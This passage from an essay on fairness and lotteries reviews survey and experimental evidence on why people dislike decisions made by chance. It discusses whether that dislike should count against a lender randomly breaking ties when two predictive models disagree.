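|---|---|
| Negotiate until a community volunteers | 70.4% |
| Existing procedure (expert search, then a local veto) | 57.8% |
| Decision by foreign experts | 34.9% |
| National referendum | 33.5% |
| Lottery with equal chances | 26.2% |
| Offer compensation to communities that accept | 20.4% |
| Choose the community that would pay least to avoid it | 2.9% |

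These figures come from 206 people and exclude residents of Wolfenschiessen, the community the developer eventually recommended. The lottery also ranked fifth for fairness, ahead of only the two methods that relied on money. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people see lotteries as fair but inefficient.

The lottery also ranked fifth for safety, which is strange if every method would choose among safe sites. Some people may not have believed that the sites were equally safe, so they weren't judging a lottery between equals either. A 1994 Austrian survey cited by Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues addressed this doubt more directly. Its researchers suggested a lottery only if the communities were about equal on the criteria that participants themselves thought important, and 62% still rejected it as unfair.

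The two most popular Swiss methods let the affected community say no, which a lottery doesn't, so a preference for local control could explain much of the result. It would not explain why people preferred a decision by foreign experts to a lottery, though the margin was fairly small.

The criminologist Edna Erez reported in 1985 that prisoners, who are used to other people making decisions about them, rated random assignment the least fair way of choosing among them.

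### Evidence that people accept a draw

Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, finding strong support for weighted lotteries. They followed 301 people from 2020 to 2022 and asked them how to allocate medical resources between two patients of different ages. They analysed the answers with a model close to Broome's weighted lottery, and report that 17% of participants favoured equal chances, 63% gave priority to the younger patient and 20% to the older.

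Those percentages alone don't show how many people want a lottery. Someone who favours the younger patient could give them a 60% chance of treatment, which is a weighted lottery, or a 100% chance, which is an ordinary decision. The conclusion depends on whether participants could choose certainty and how many did. If they could only set the odds, the study measured which lottery they liked best, not whether they preferred a lottery to a doctor's decision. The results do suggest that most people who accept a lottery between patients of different ages would not want even odds, which may partly explain the low ratings for unweighted lotteries elsewhere.

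Laboratory games provide clearer evidence that a draw can make an unequal result acceptable. In one game in *Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2005), two players want different outcomes but both do badly if they can't agree. One proposes an outcome and the other accepts or rejects it. Players accepted and rejected proposals in much the same pattern whether the options included a fair draw or an equal division. In another game, players were more willing to accept a lopsided result from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. People cared about both how unequal a result was and how it came about.

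Neither player had a better claim to the money, such as being sicker or more deserving, so the games are a good test of how people judge lotteries between equal claims but a poor guide to what they think when useful information is available. Players also gave something up when they rejected a proposal, while survey participants lose nothing by rejecting a lottery. Even with real money and no difference in merit, most participants in *Rituals of Reason* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2022) voted against a lottery when the alternative was just as unpredictable but looked more like a contest.

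After the 2015 earthquakes in Nepal, the government planned to move whole communities to safer ground and had to decide which household got which plot. Holland and Bhusal (2020), in *Why give up the ability to choose?*, asked 672 households to compare two lotteries. One would assign each household a plot at random. The other would draw the households' names in a random order and let each choose from the remaining plots. In computer simulations, the lottery with a choice was 440% more likely to give a household the plot it wanted, yet almost half of the households preferred the one without a choice.

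The villagers cared about the result. On average, households would have paid nine months' income for a better plot, and the share willing to move fell from 99% to 53% if they were to get their least favourite plot. The researchers found no sign that the preference came from misunderstanding, fear of risk, social pressure or altruism. Both options were lotteries, so the study doesn't show whether the villagers would have preferred officials to allocate the land. But it does show that some people don't mind leaving more to chance than necessary, even when the decision matters a great deal to them.

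Thomas and colleagues describe a study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues of whether people passed over for the first doses of a vaccine would take it later. The probability of refusal was 22% higher if they had lost a lottery than if nobody had explained how the doses were allocated. It was higher still if the doses had gone to certain priority groups, such as people living in areas with more infections. A method that is unpopular in surveys can therefore still cause less resentment among those who lose than some alternatives do.

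### Which schemes lasted

Lotteries for school and university places have had a difficult history. In 2009, French-speaking Belgium tried to allocate places at oversubscribed secondary schools at random. Some parents and journalists called the policy the "lottery law", and it lasted only a year. According to Bouacida and Foucart, the criteria that replaced it were still in use in 2021. France's national system for university admissions drew lots to break ties when courses were full. After much criticism, the government replaced that system in 2018 with one that used many more criteria.

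In England, school admissions still use lotteries, but in a smaller role. Brighton and Hove introduced a random tie-break in 2008, used only after a rule based on where pupils live, and cities such as Birmingham have used lotteries as a last resort. The 2014 admissions code allowed such uses but barred local authorities from making random allocation their main way of choosing between applicants. The subject was still sensitive enough in 2017 that the Conservative Party's manifesto promised never to introduce a mandatory lottery-based admissions policy. Dutch medical schools have also used lotteries, as Thomas and colleagues mention. The Dutch government abolished these lotteries in 2017 but has since allowed them again.

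Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues argue that people accept lotteries only when someone has already made sure that every possible result is competent. In the seventeenth century, the University of Basel assigned professors to subjects by lot, so the mathematician Jakob Bernoulli taught medicine for some time. The researchers think this was tolerable because the university had appointed only capable, broadly educated scholars. They also quote Elster, who knew of no social lottery without some screening for need or merit before or after the draw.

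Screening may be necessary for a lottery to survive, but it isn't enough, since the French lottery was only a tie-break and was still abolished. Survival may also depend on who loses. School and university lotteries disappoint many families at once every year, and those families can vote. Bouacida and Foucart note that entrants to the US green card lottery are by definition not citizens, so their opinion of it has no direct effect on US politics. Similarly, the people who decide to allocate social housing by lot are unlikely to apply for it themselves. If so, a lottery's survival may be better evidence that its entrants lack the power to end it than that they think it fair.

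Research funding is a useful contrast because academics often run the schemes as well as apply to them. Bouacida and Foucart cite evidence that reviewers spend a lot of time ranking projects of similar quality and do about as well as chance. Although this is close to the strongest case for a lottery, funders have largely ignored proposals to break these ties at random. The exceptions include the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which began a pilot for its Explorer grants in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. The British Academy has since introduced partly random selection for small grants. These schemes can last without convincing most academics, since each funder needs to persuade only its own board and applicants.

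There are few examples of medical lotteries outside the United States. Oregon used a lottery to allocate access to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and some US vaccine programmes drew lots within priority groups. During the pandemic, a system of 35 hospitals in Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland rationed antibody treatment for COVID-19 through a weighted lottery covering more than 10,000 people. The lottery was designed so that people from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods would be offered the drug. According to The Cancer Letter's *UPMC “weighted” lottery program improved equity in allocation of scarce medication*, an analysis by clinicians and scientists from the University of Pittsburgh and the hospital system found that the lottery was feasible and could make access more equal.

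That is evidence that hospitals can run a weighted lottery under pressure, but not that patients liked it. Thomas and colleagues note that Americans rated the vaccine lottery more highly than people in any other developed country surveyed. They suggest that experience with other lotteries, such as the immigration lottery, may have made Americans more accepting, but the US might equally have more lotteries because Americans already minded them less.

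### What the law allows

Governments can't always use chance to make decisions. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Bouacida and Foucart take this to forbid random devices in administrative decisions, and cite the Supreme Court's ruling in *Judulang v. Holder* (2011).

The case was about a deportation rule, so the ruling doesn't settle whether lotteries are acceptable. Joel Judulang was a long-term US resident facing deportation after a criminal conviction. Immigration officials would consider letting someone like him stay only if the legal ground for deporting them closely matched one of the grounds for refusing people entry. The Court held that this test was arbitrary because it had nothing to do with whether a person deserved to stay. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Court would immediately reject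 a policy of flipping a coin to decide who could apply to stay. When the government argued that its test saved money, she replied that a coin flip would be cheap too.

The comparison counts against an agency that wants to toss a coin over each ambiguous prediction, especially if its main reason is to save the cost of a human review. But officials in Judulang's case did not have a fixed number of permits to share out, and the law gave them relevant facts to consider about each person. Congress created the green card lottery, which has far more eligible applicants than visas, so US law doesn't treat every official use of chance as arbitrary.

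The Act also applies only to federal agencies, not private banks or hospitals. An agency with 500 training places and 1,000 equally qualified applicants could probably explain why it drew lots. It would have much more trouble explaining a random choice between two models that disagree about whether someone qualifies for a benefit that everyone eligible is supposed to receive.

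## Why do people dislike decisions made by chance?

Many people who reject lotteries in surveys may think that a doctor or a committee would choose better. But people also tend to reject chance when they agree that no option is better than the others. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments on the reasons for this, mostly with Dutch students, including the hospital-bed experiments mentioned in the previous section. Other researchers have since tested some of the possible explanations with real money.

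### Equal reasons, but no coin

Most of the ten experiments use the same dilemma. A car accident has critically injured a woman of 69 and a man of 32, and the hospital has only one free intensive care bed. One doctor would save the woman because the man caused the accident, another would save the man because he has longer to live, and a third thinks both arguments are equally strong.

In the first experiment, 59% of one group agreed that the arguments were equally strong. Only 17% of another group chose the coin, even though the third doctor recommended it. If the two groups were alike, at least 42% of the students would have thought the arguments equal and still refused the coin. In a second dilemma, two patients needed the same kidney. One was younger, and the other had a better chance of a successful transplant. 53% thought the arguments equal, and 26% chose the coin.

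Refusing to toss a coin isn't necessarily inconsistent, since standard decision theory never requires a toss. But the choices people make instead may not be neutral. Of the 48 students who refused the coin in the first experiment, 31 would have saved the man. If doctors chose in the same way, older patients would lose most of these supposed ties.

### High stakes and sacred values

People may feel that some things are too important to leave to chance. Psychologists call a value *protected*, or sacred, if people refuse to trade it for anything else, as many do with human life. Keren and Teigen suggest that random decisions are especially objectionable when they involve a protected value. They compared life-and-death choices with two less important ones: which of two authors to name first on a paper when both want to be, and whether two undecided friends should go to a play or a jazz concert.

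| Decision | Judged the reasons equal | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (first experiment) | 59% | 17% |
| Kidney | 53% | 26% |
| First author | 42% | 30% |
| Evening out | 42% | 52% |

The gap vanished for the evening out, and for authorship it was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people accept a coin more readily as the stakes fall. This is clear for the evening out but doubtful for authorship, because the 17% was the lowest of four results for the standard intensive-care dilemma. Later groups gave 31%, 23% and 30%, for a combined 25%, not far below the 30% for authorship. About seven in ten students would not have tossed a coin over authorship, as Watson and Crick did, even though nobody's life depended on it.

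Making the result of the toss less final didn't make the coin more popular either. In one version the hospital had two places, a modern one that gave an 80% chance of survival and an old one that gave 40%. Losing the toss no longer meant certain death, but 29% chose the coin, compared with 31% in the standard version. Keren and Teigen think life remains a protected value even when only a chance of survival is at stake, but they didn't ask whether the students held life sacred. Sacred values also can't be the only reason for the dislike, because the paid experiments described below found that people vote against lotteries even for a bonus of less than two dollars.

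### Hoping for a better answer

People may also refuse to toss a coin because they expect to find a better answer with more thought. To test this, Keren and Teigen changed the story to make the deadlock more obvious. In the standard version, 23% chose the coin, compared with 48% when the story stressed that both doctors were sticking firmly to their views, and 40% when the third doctor asked the others whether there was any better option than chance.

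Both increases are statistically significant, so the hope for a better answer probably explains some of the resistance. The first increase may have another cause, because the two stubborn doctors are in a dispute and people are used to settling disputes with a coin. Still, more than half of the students refused the coin in every version.

The researchers then removed the differences between the patients by replacing the man and the older woman with two middle-aged women and leaving out who had caused the accident. Students who read this version first rated a coin toss 3.0 out of 10 for acceptability, no better than the 3.3 that other students gave it in the original dilemma. The coin toss scored higher, at 5.5, only among students who had already rated the original. Students who read the version with two women first gave it 1.7 in the original. Apparently, people recognize a tie only after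 they have seen a case that isn't one. A rejected loan applicant usually sees only their own case, so telling them that two models disagree may not make a lottery seem more reasonable.

Patients also show this reluctance in real medical trials. *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, a study of people with cancer, notes that patients prefer a doctor to choose their treatment rather than have it assigned at random. But patients with few options may accept random assignment to get access to a new drug, while those who already have an established treatment are more likely to see it as a loss of care. Doctors also find it hard to declare two treatments equally good, and tend to look for a further reason to prefer one, according to research cited by Bouacida and Foucart.

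Some objections to trials may have little to do with chance. People show *experiment aversion* when they rate an experiment less favourably than the treatments it compares. Mazar and colleagues ran one close replication of the original study and six looser ones, and concluded that the effect was not robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the close replication reproduced the effect perfectly and that the looser ones changed the scenarios and the questions. Even if the effect is real, people may mind being experimented on more than they mind a random draw.

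### "Toss a coin" or "give an equal chance"?

Letting a coin decide who lives may sound more callous than giving both patients an equal chance. Keren and Teigen gave the intensive-care dilemma to three groups of about 40 students and varied only the name of the third option.

| Third option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 30% |
| Use a random device | 67% |
| Give both an equal chance | 78% |

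In a fourth group, 67% judged the reasons equal, so with the abstract wording the gap between judging and choosing disappeared. The researchers explain this with *construal level theory*, which says that people judge an abstract plan by its purpose and a concrete one by what it involves. The 78% may have a simpler explanation, since "give an equal chance" doesn't mention a draw and some students may have imagined that the doctors would treat both patients as well as they could. "Use a random device" is harder to misread, and it was still more than twice as popular as the coin.

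The students did not dislike coins in particular. When other students had to choose among four methods described as random, 35% preferred the coin, 29% asking a nurse to decide, 22% picking a room number at random, and 14% having a nurse draw a name blindly. The coin also came first when students ranked the methods by fairness (39%) or by randomness (51%).

Concrete wording can't explain much of the result in the survey by Meyer and colleagues. The random rule lost about seven in ten comparisons, even though its wording, "choose the outcome randomly", is closer to "use a random device" than to "toss a coin". An important difference is that the survey participants could often choose a human expert instead of chance, while the students in the intensive-care experiment had to choose a patient themselves if they rejected chance.

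Some people care how a draw is run even when the odds are the same. In a survey by Eliaz and Rubinstein, which Bouacida and Foucart summarise, about 30% of people consistently rated some random methods as fairer than others. These people prefer familiar methods that involve everyone and treat everyone the same until late in the process. They also prefer methods that don't make the person running the draw feel responsible for the result.

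### Do people think a coin toss is fair?

*Decisions by coin toss* is subtitled "Inappropriate but fair", but its experiments only partly support the claim that coin tosses are seen as fair. When Keren and Teigen asked students for the fairest option in the intensive-care dilemma, only 36% chose the coin, although 76% of another group thought the arguments equally fair. Asking about fairness made little difference, since 31% of students at the same college chose the coin when the question didn't mention it.

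Students also gave the coin low ratings when asked directly about fairness. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read only one story rated it 2.8 for the man and the older woman and 3.5 for the two middle-aged women. The rating rose above the midpoint, to 5.3, only for the two women and only among students who had already rated the other story. The claim that people think a coin is fair rests mainly on their ranking of the four random methods. They ranked the coin as the fairest of these, but they could still think it unfair to randomise at all.

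The researchers argue that a coin gives people equal chances but fails as a fair procedure because nobody can see a reason for the result. This is plausible, but they didn't ask about the two kinds of fairness separately. In all four comparisons, the average fairness rating was within half a point of the average acceptability rating. The students may have answered both questions by reporting how much they disliked the idea.

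People rate a coin toss higher when they have reason to suspect favouritism. In the kidney dilemma, participants rated it 3.73 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient, but 5.53 when the doctor was a distant relative of one of them. This fits Stone's argument for lotteries better than Broome's, which applies even when the decision-maker is impartial.

However, if participants feared favouritism, they should also have found it much less acceptable for the doctor to give the kidney to the relative. That rating fell only slightly, from 6.4 to 6.2 for one patient and from 6.5 to 6.0 for the other. The fall may be small by chance, since each group had fewer than 30 people, or participants may have liked the coin better without distrusting the doctor much.

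Even people who approve of a draw beforehand may change their minds when they see the result. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) found that the most common pattern in a laboratory experiment was to choose equal chances in advance and then switch to the option with fairer outcomes afterwards. People can also change their minds after tossing a coin in their own lives. According to *This outcome feels right!*, about 46% of a German sample had tossed a coin to help them make a decision. But people often notice that they like or dislike the result, and may ignore it or toss again, because they are using the coin to find out what they want rather than to let it decide.

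### The rituals of reason

Elster thought that people dislike lotteries because they can't bear to admit that they have run out of reasons. Several of these researchers quote his line that "rather than accept the limits of reason, we prefer the rituals of reason". Keren and Teigen give the example of Italy's semi-final against the Soviet Union in the 1968 European football championship, which Italy won on a coin toss. Football's authorities found this so unsatisfactory that they replaced the coin with penalty kicks. Keren and Teigen argue that penalties are also largely luck, but look like a test of skill.

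Courts also care about how a decision looks. Michigan's Supreme Court reprimanded a judge who had tossed a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. A New York judge also faced censure after tossing a coin to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. Critics objected that he had reached the sentence without reasons, though they didn't say that either sentence would have been wrong.

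Bouacida and Foucart tested Elster's idea by letting people choose how to award a bonus to half of their group. One option was a lottery. The researchers gave each person five guesses about whether digits in the next day's Washington, D.C. lottery would be odd or even, or let them choose the guesses, and the half with the most correct guesses won. The alternative was one of three procedures that also rewarded half of the group:

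- In *rock-paper-scissors*, each person had five moves, fixed in advance, and played them against everyone else.
- In *paintings*, people tried to guess which picture in each of five pairs one of the researchers preferred.
- In *time*, an algorithm turned a time of day into a five-digit code and ranked the codes by complicated rules. In *Rituals of Reasons* (2024), their guide to repeating the experiments, the researchers say they designed it to look as unreasonable as possible.

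People couldn't predict how well they would do in any of these procedures, as the correlation between expecting to win and actually winning was close to zero. Still, the first two look like contests of skill, while the third is obviously arbitrary. In the first experiment, with 1,324 people recruited online, 61% voted for one of the apparent contests over the lottery, but only 43% voted for the arbitrary algorithm. People seemed to object less to chance than to the lack of anything resembling a reason.

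A second experiment, with 577 people, makes this less clear. Bouacida and Foucart (2024), in *Data Analysis for the Paper*, report that 78% chose rock-paper-scissors over the lottery and that 56% also chose the arbitrary algorithm. The researchers hadn't expected a majority for the algorithm, but they consider this result more robust than the earlier one because the sample was representative of the US population.

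The 78% and 56% can't be compared directly with the 61% and 43%, because of who made the choices within each procedure. In the second experiment, people picked their own moves or time of day but had no say over the lottery guesses. The first experiment tried every combination:

| What people could choose for themselves | Rock-paper-scissors preferred to lottery | Paintings preferred to lottery | Algorithm preferred to lottery |
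|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the alternative only | 74.5% | 66.0% | 46.1% |
| Entries in both | 58.6% | 59.6% | 41.6% |
| Entries in neither | 65.1% | 62.6% | 48.1% |
| Entries in the lottery only | 51.4% | 51.8% | 37.4% |
| Second experiment: entries in the alternative only | 78.0% | – | 55.9% |

In the two middle rows, people had the same control over both options, so these rows are the fairest test of whether people dislike chance itself. About 60% or more preferred an apparent contest to the lottery, while a little under half preferred the arbitrary algorithm. The 56% majority for the algorithm outside these rows is narrow (p = 0.044), and some of it may come from people's control over the time of day. So there is good evidence that people prefer something that looks like a reason, but little evidence that they would choose just any procedure over an open lottery.

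Overconfidence could explain some of the votes for rock-paper-scissors. In the second experiment, 72.5% of people expected to win at it, compared with 56% for the lottery, although only half could win either game. But 63% of those who expected to win *only* the lottery still chose rock-paper-scissors, apparently giving up what they thought was a better chance of the money.

An extra version of the game suggests that people prefer it to a lottery even when the better player doesn't win. After participants had picked their moves, the researchers told them that the *losers* of rock-paper-scissors would get the bonus. Participants still chose the game over the lottery about as often as before, 73% of the time when they had no control over the lottery and 59% when they did. Bouacida and Foucart point out that people may value the ritual of playing more than merit, or may not have noticed the rule.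 The researchers left this version out of their later analysis.

People appeared to hold these preferences strongly. In their second experiment, Bouacida and Foucart asked participants for the smallest payment that would make them switch to the other procedure. Only 3% said they would switch for nothing. Those who chose rock-paper-scissors wanted $1.41 on average, and those who chose the lottery wanted $1.39. These amounts are probably too high, since both procedures had the same success rate and a 50% chance of a $2 bonus is worth only $1 on average. But the similar amounts suggest that the minority who preferred the lottery felt as strongly as the majority.

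Some institutions have avoided open lotteries by using arbitrary rules or by not publicising the draw. Irish universities used random numbers to separate applicants with the same exam score, and people complained that this was unfair and happened too often. The government changed the points for each grade from multiples of five to numbers such as 37, 46, 56 and 66, which produce fewer ties. According to Bouacida and Foucart, the government doesn't hide that it chose these numbers mainly to reduce ties and that they have no other meaning. In 2020 the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, a German research funder, had 33 applications close to its cut-off and couldn't hold another meeting because of the pandemic. It drew lots, which it considered as fair as peer review, but decided not to publicise this to the applicants.

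### Control

The table also shows that control increased support for the lottery. The share who voted for it rose from 39% to 50% when people could make their own guesses, even though choosing odd or even for each digit couldn't improve anyone's odds. Support for the lottery ranged from 26% against rock-paper-scissors with control to 63% against the arbitrary algorithm without it. The researchers suggest letting people take part in the draws that affect them, and say they know of no real allocation system that does this while also making the draw transparent. A lender that already publishes how it runs a draw could cheaply let each applicant choose a number.

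People may value control because they overrate their own ability or because they like being in charge. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) tried to separate these reasons in *Preference for Control vs. Random Dictatorship*. Their student participants looked for the cheapest of four baskets of fruit and vegetables, and a correct answer could earn £5. Before each task, they chose whether their pay would depend on their own answer or on another student's. They had already estimated how likely they and the other student were to be right. By those estimates, relying on themselves was the better choice 54% of the time, but they did so 66% of the time, apparently giving up expected pay to keep control.

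Another group of students chose between their own answer and a lottery that was equally likely to use their answer or the other student's. They chose their own answer only 52% of the time, about as often as their estimates justified. This is surprising if people put a fixed value on control. Suppose a student thinks their own answer has a 60% chance of being right and the other student's has 65%, and values control at ten percentage points. Their own answer is then worth 70 to them, and the other student's is worth 65. The lottery has a 62.5% chance of success, and if half the control is worth five points, the lottery is worth 67.5. The student should prefer their own answer to either alternative.

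The students therefore seem to have minded giving control to another person more than leaving some of it to chance. This is evidence against a general dislike of randomness, but the lottery decided only whose answer counted, and skill still determined whether that answer was right. Holland and Bhusal also found in Nepal that not everyone wants more control over a lottery.

### Responsibility

Keren and Teigen suggest that people object to random decisions partly because whoever tosses the coin gives up responsibility, yet may still feel guilty about the result. They didn't test this directly, and experiments that tested it have found that being responsible for a decision can make leaving it to chance more attractive.

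*Not taking responsibility* (2017) reports four experiments, one of which used real rewards, in which participants were asked to decide which of two equally deserving people should receive a reward. They tended to discard the reward rather than choose between the two, but were significantly less likely to discard it if they could let a random device decide. They seem to have been less troubled by the unequal result than by having to choose who would lose.

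An earlier experiment by Beattie and colleagues found something similar. Participants imagined being in charge of an inheritance that included a valuable piano, which only one of two sisters could have. Most (63%) preferred that someone else toss a coin, while 29% preferred to choose a sister themselves. Keren and Teigen reply that in this case another person tosses the coin and nobody's life is at stake. One of them and a co-author once asked a colleague to toss a coin for the order of their names. She hesitated, then had someone else decide which name would be heads.

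These results could fit together if decision-makers like to avoid responsibility and the people affected want someone they can hold to account. Estache and colleagues read the research in roughly this way, saying that people are happy to let chance decide other people's outcomes but less willing to let it decide their own. This can't be the full explanation, because the students in the intensive-care dilemma rejected the coin when it would decide for strangers. Settling the question would take an experiment in which decision-makers and the people affected judge the same draw.

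### Which explanations have researchers tested for predictive models?

Meyer and colleagues measured how much people disliked the random rule for ambiguous predictions, but they say their survey can't determine why. Nearly all the direct evidence about the reasons comes from studies of other kinds of decisions.

| Explanation | Evidence from other decisions | Evidence for predictive models |
|---|---|---|
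| Demand for reasons | Good, from paid choices | No direct test |
| Control | Some, but the effect varies | No direct test |
| Responsibility | Mixed | No direct test |
| Hope of a better answer | Some | Indirect, with no effect on the random rule |
| Sacred values | Tested only through the stakes | Tested only through the stakes, with a weak effect |
| Concrete wording | One small experiment | No direct test |
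| Belief that a machine can find the answer | None | Conjecture |

The survey tested the hope explanation indirectly and found that people minded chance no less in tasks with no objectively right answer. But in those tasks both fixed defaults did better, default-good by 0.108 and default-bad by 0.089. Meyer and colleagues hadn't predicted this and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so it may be a fluke. If it is real, people who see no right answer may prefer a fixed rule to a draw.

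The most convincing explanation for why participants preferred the ignore rule to the random rule is that people want decisions to have reasons. Keeping the first AI, which usually agreed with human experts, may have seemed like following a good adviser, although the second AI was equally good. In that respect, the ignore rule resembled rock-paper-scissors more than the arbitrary algorithm. When people had equal control over the arbitrary algorithm and the lottery, slightly under half the votes went to the algorithm, so people might like the ignore rule less if they learned that the choice of model had depended on a random seed.

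Meyer and colleagues suggest an explanation specific to machine learning. People may be used to lotteries, but they may assume that a system that learns from data could learn the best answer, and that chance is too crude a tool. The researchers recommend testing whether people become more comfortable with the random rule after learning that models make mistakes and that there is often no single best solution. The lender's two models would suit such an experiment, because the first does no better than a coin flip on the applicants about whom the two models disagree.

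## Should public dislike count against a random rule?

Most people dislike the random rule, but a lender that wants to treat applicants fairly still has to decide how much weight to give that dislike. The public may have noticed something wrong with lotteries that philosophers have missed, or may only be reacting to words like "coin toss". There is a case for respecting the dislike even if it is mistaken, because people should have some say in how banks, hospitals and governments judge them.

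### Can dislike be evidence of unfairness?

Philosophers have argued about how to use public opinion in the ethics of self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online game created in 2016, millions of people chose whom a car with failed brakes should kill. They tended to save the young over the old and people of high social status over those of low status. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the game's creators, claims only a "modest yet valuable" role for such data in making policy.

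Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, agree that governments shouldn't simply follow the majority, since majorities have often held views we now recognise as prejudice. But they also think governments can't ignore the public and rely on ethical theory. That would create "the tyranny of the unusual few", because ethical theories rest partly on philosophers' own intuitions about cases.

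This is a fair challenge to defenders of lotteries. Broome's argument depends on the intuition that tossing a coin between two equally sick patients is fairer than picking one. Someone who relies on that intuition can't dismiss the opposite one just because it is an intuition.

Savulescu and colleagues give an intuition more weight if people in many cultures share it, and less if it comes from bias. The dislike of lotteries is shared fairly widely across cultures. In the vaccine survey by Thomas and colleagues, people in all 14 countries rated the lottery below the expert committee. But the committee could use medical information that the lottery ignored, so the survey is better evidence for using relevant information than against breaking ties by chance.

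The dislike might also reflect what organisations owe the people they judge. A rejected applicant can reasonably want a reason that has to do with them and someone accountable for the decision, and a coin toss provides neither.

A defender of the random rule can reply that the lender could supply much of this by explaining that its models disagreed, publishing the details of the draw and naming a manager responsible for it. The lender still couldn't give a reason why this applicant lost and another won, but it couldn't give a good one under the ignore rule either. If the lender owes applicants a serious search for a reason, that supports human review when the reviewer might learn something new, but not sticking with the first model. If people still objected to a lottery after hearing all this, their objection would be much better evidence that chance itself is unfair.

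### Do wording effects debunk the dislike?

A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief comes from something unrelated to whether it is true. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong makes one about moral intuitions in general. He argues that many of our moral judgements change with irrelevant differences in wording or order, so they are unreliable and we need independent support before we rely on them.

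Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the answer depends on how many judgements the wording changes. If 90% of people call an action right under one wording and 20% do under another, about 70% would have answered differently had they seen the other version. In the experiments that found an effect, the average difference was only about 20 percentage points, so about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of being wrong.

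By this measure, the dislike of lotteries looks less stable than most moral judgements. In the Dutch intensive-care experiment, replacing "toss a coin" with "use a random device" raised support by 37 points, from 30% to 67%. But each group had only about 40 students, and they were choosing what to do rather than judging what was right. Demaree-Cotton leaves out such studies because they don't directly test moral beliefs, and notes that questions of this kind seem to produce larger effects.

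Each student saw only one wording, so 37% is the smallest share who would have answered differently under the other wording. The share could be as high as 97% if none of the 30% who chose the coin would have chosen the random device. That is very unlikely, but it illustrates why Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers should show the same people both versions.

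Even a large effect wouldn't show that lotteries are fair. If wording explains why students disliked the coin, it may equally explain why they accepted the random device. Philosophers' judgements are vulnerable too. Demaree-Cotton cites an experiment about whether someone is obliged to shoot one captive to save several others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the person was "you" and 53% when it was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%, a change of similar size in the opposite direction. (Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is morally irrelevant, since we know more about ourselves than about Jim.)

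Wording can also affect how strongly people object to a random rule. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that this matters even if it doesn't change which side they take. A regulator might want to know whether the public mildly prefers another rule or finds lotteries intolerable, and answers to a single wording are a poor guide to that.

Another debunking argument is based on the finding that many students thought the reasons for saving each patient were equally strong, yet few chose the coin. This is less convincing, because equal reasons don't oblige anyone to toss a coin. But someone who thinks the reasons are equal, refuses the coin and saves the younger patient can't defend the choice by saying the reasons favoured that patient.

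### Compared with what?

People's answers also depend on which options they are given. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020), a critique of the Moral Machine experiment, found that 87.7% of people chose to save women when they had to choose between men and women. When another group also had the option to treat both equally, 97.9% chose it.

The game's creators replied that only the first two options contained the word "kill", and that one could just as accurately describe the third as killing people indiscriminately. In a later study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option to mention killing. Support for that option fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% of people still wanted cars to ignore gender.

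An instruction to treat two people equally doesn't specify which way a car should steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore gave 102 people more specific options. In each dilemma, participants could choose which of two people the car should kill, or choose a rule that ignored who they were. They preferred the impartial rule 76% of the time when the rule was to take no action, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim.

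So chance can be popular. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the random rule's 28% in the survey by Meyer and colleagues, but the difference makes sense. For the car, the alternative to chance was killing someone because of their age, gender or social status, whereas the survey's alternatives included asking a doctor. People can consistently prefer chance to discrimination and an expert to chance. A change in the alternatives, unlike a change of wording, gives them a good reason to answer differently.

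Paulo and colleagues conclude that people mainly want impartiality, and that chance is only one way to achieve it. The popularity of inaction may help explain why people prefer the ignore rule to the random rule, since the ignore rule also leaves an existing course unchanged. But an existing course can favour one side. A car that always stays in its lane will kill whoever is there, and a lender that keeps its first model will keep refusing the same kinds of applicant.

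### Does an unpopular rule lack legitimacy?

A fair procedure can still fail because people won't accept it. Applicants may stop trusting the lender, and voters may abolish the lottery. There is also a moral argument that people in a democracy are entitled to help make the rules that govern them. Savulescu and colleagues think public support is a reason in favour of a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it.

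However, having a right to a say in a rule doesn't entitle people to the rule they prefer. Savulescu and colleagues accept that an unpopular law is legitimate if the public took part in the process that produced it, for instance by electing the legislators. The argument for giving the public a say also applies more clearly to a tax office than to a private bank, whose customers may be able to go elsewhere. And the majority may prefer a procedure that harms a minority. Public support for human review wouldn't make it fair if reviewers were harsher towards one racial group, as judges were in the Kentucky bail study.

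Surveys are also an unreliable guide to what people will accept in practice. Savulescu and colleagues note that fewer than 45% of pregnant women surveyed said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. Someone who rejects a lottery in a questionnaire might likewise apply to a lender that uses one, especially if other lenders have refused them.

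Savulescu and colleagues propose a way to combine public opinion with ethical theory. Policymakers would first discard survey results that depend on wording, misunderstanding or an unrepresentative sample. They would then compare the remaining views with several serious ethical theories, and reject a popular view if it conflicts with most of them. They would give public opinion the most influence where reasonable theories conflict with each other.

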